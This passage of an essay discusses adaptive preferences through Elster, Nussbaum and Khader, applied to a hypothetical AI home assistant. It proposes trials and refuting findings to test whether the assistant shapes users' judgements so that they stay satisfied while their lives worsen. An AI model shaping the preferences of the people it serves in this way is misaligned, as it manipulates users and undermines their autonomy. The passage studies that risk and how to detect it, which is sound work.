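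Philosophers discuss a similar problem, which they call adaptive preferences. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes these as preferences that people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what is possible. The philosopher Jon Elster modelled them on the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He objected that such preferences aren't autonomous, because they form without the person's control, and contrasted them with deliberate efforts to change what one wants. Joan makes such an effort if she freely consents to the solitude programme, whereas Ella never made one.

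Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry that deprived people may resign themselves to very little. Their capabilities approach looks at what people are able to do and be, as well as how content they are. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and defends a list of capabilities central to a human life. An assessor following Nussbaum would ask whether Ella can make friends, go out alone and live without the assistant.

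Critics have good reasons to be wary of discounting preferences as adaptive. Everyone's preferences adapt, and a man who stops wanting to be a concert pianist may be sensible. Serene Khader complains that Nussbaum relies on compelling examples without clearly explaining what makes a preference adaptive. A deprived person may also be making the best of bad options while still wanting better ones, in which case her preferences haven't adapted. And many disabled people say their lives are good, so an outsider who dismisses this as adaptation may be mistaken.

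If the assessor judged Ella's life by Nussbaum's list, Ella would no longer be the final judge. The list could be more useful for deciding which alternatives to offer her. She might spend a summer with other people and without the assistant, and then say how she wants to live. If she asks for things she never asked for before, her earlier contentment probably reflected a lack of options. If she goes back to her old evenings, that is weaker evidence in their favour, because she has had eighteen years of one life and only a few weeks of the other.

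Communities without the assistant could provide a substitute baseline, but those that already avoid it are likely to differ in religion, income and much else. Choosing at random which towns get the service first would be better, but it requires far more people because neighbours resemble one another. Suppose 2% of the variation in judgements lies between towns and the assessor studies 500 people in each. The study then needs about 1 + 499 × 0.02 ≈ 11 times as many people. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take roughly 17,200 people per group, or 35 towns. Children in the later towns would also have to wait most of their childhood for a service that might have helped them, and some would use it at a friend's house anyway.

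Varying the system is easier. The manufacturer could randomly give families different versions that parents would find acceptable, such as one that often suggests inviting friends round, one that suggests hobbies at home, and one that speaks only when spoken to. If the children grow up preferring whatever their version suggested, and are equally satisfied in all three groups, the software is shaping their judgements. This would be a real version of the parallel worlds in the case of Thomas and his doctor. The test can't detect an effect that every version shares, such as a general preference for talking to machines.

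### Findings that should count against the claim

The assessor should decide how large a shift matters before the trial starts, because afterwards the manufacturer will have reasons to call any shift small. A change in people's judgements isn't enough by itself to show that they have stopped being the judges, since they may have learned something true, as Joan did about her tablet. An assessor should reject the claim that people remain the judges on findings such as these:

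- Users become more satisfied than the comparison group while their vignette ratings, sleep and contact with others all point to a worse life, and seeing their own earlier answers makes many of them withdraw their approval.
- Different versions of the system lead similar people to want different things, and everyone is equally pleased with the result.
- A change that nobody consented to fades during a break, and people then say they would have refused it.
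- The average hardly moves, but lonely, ill or confused users shift a long way.
- Users approve test proposals that contradict their own recorded wishes about as often as they approve good ones.
- The manufacturer kept no early records and no comparison group, and never tried different versions.

The last finding doesn't show that the assistant has changed anyone. But the manufacturer claims that its users are still the judges, and it has no evidence for that without any of these comparisons.
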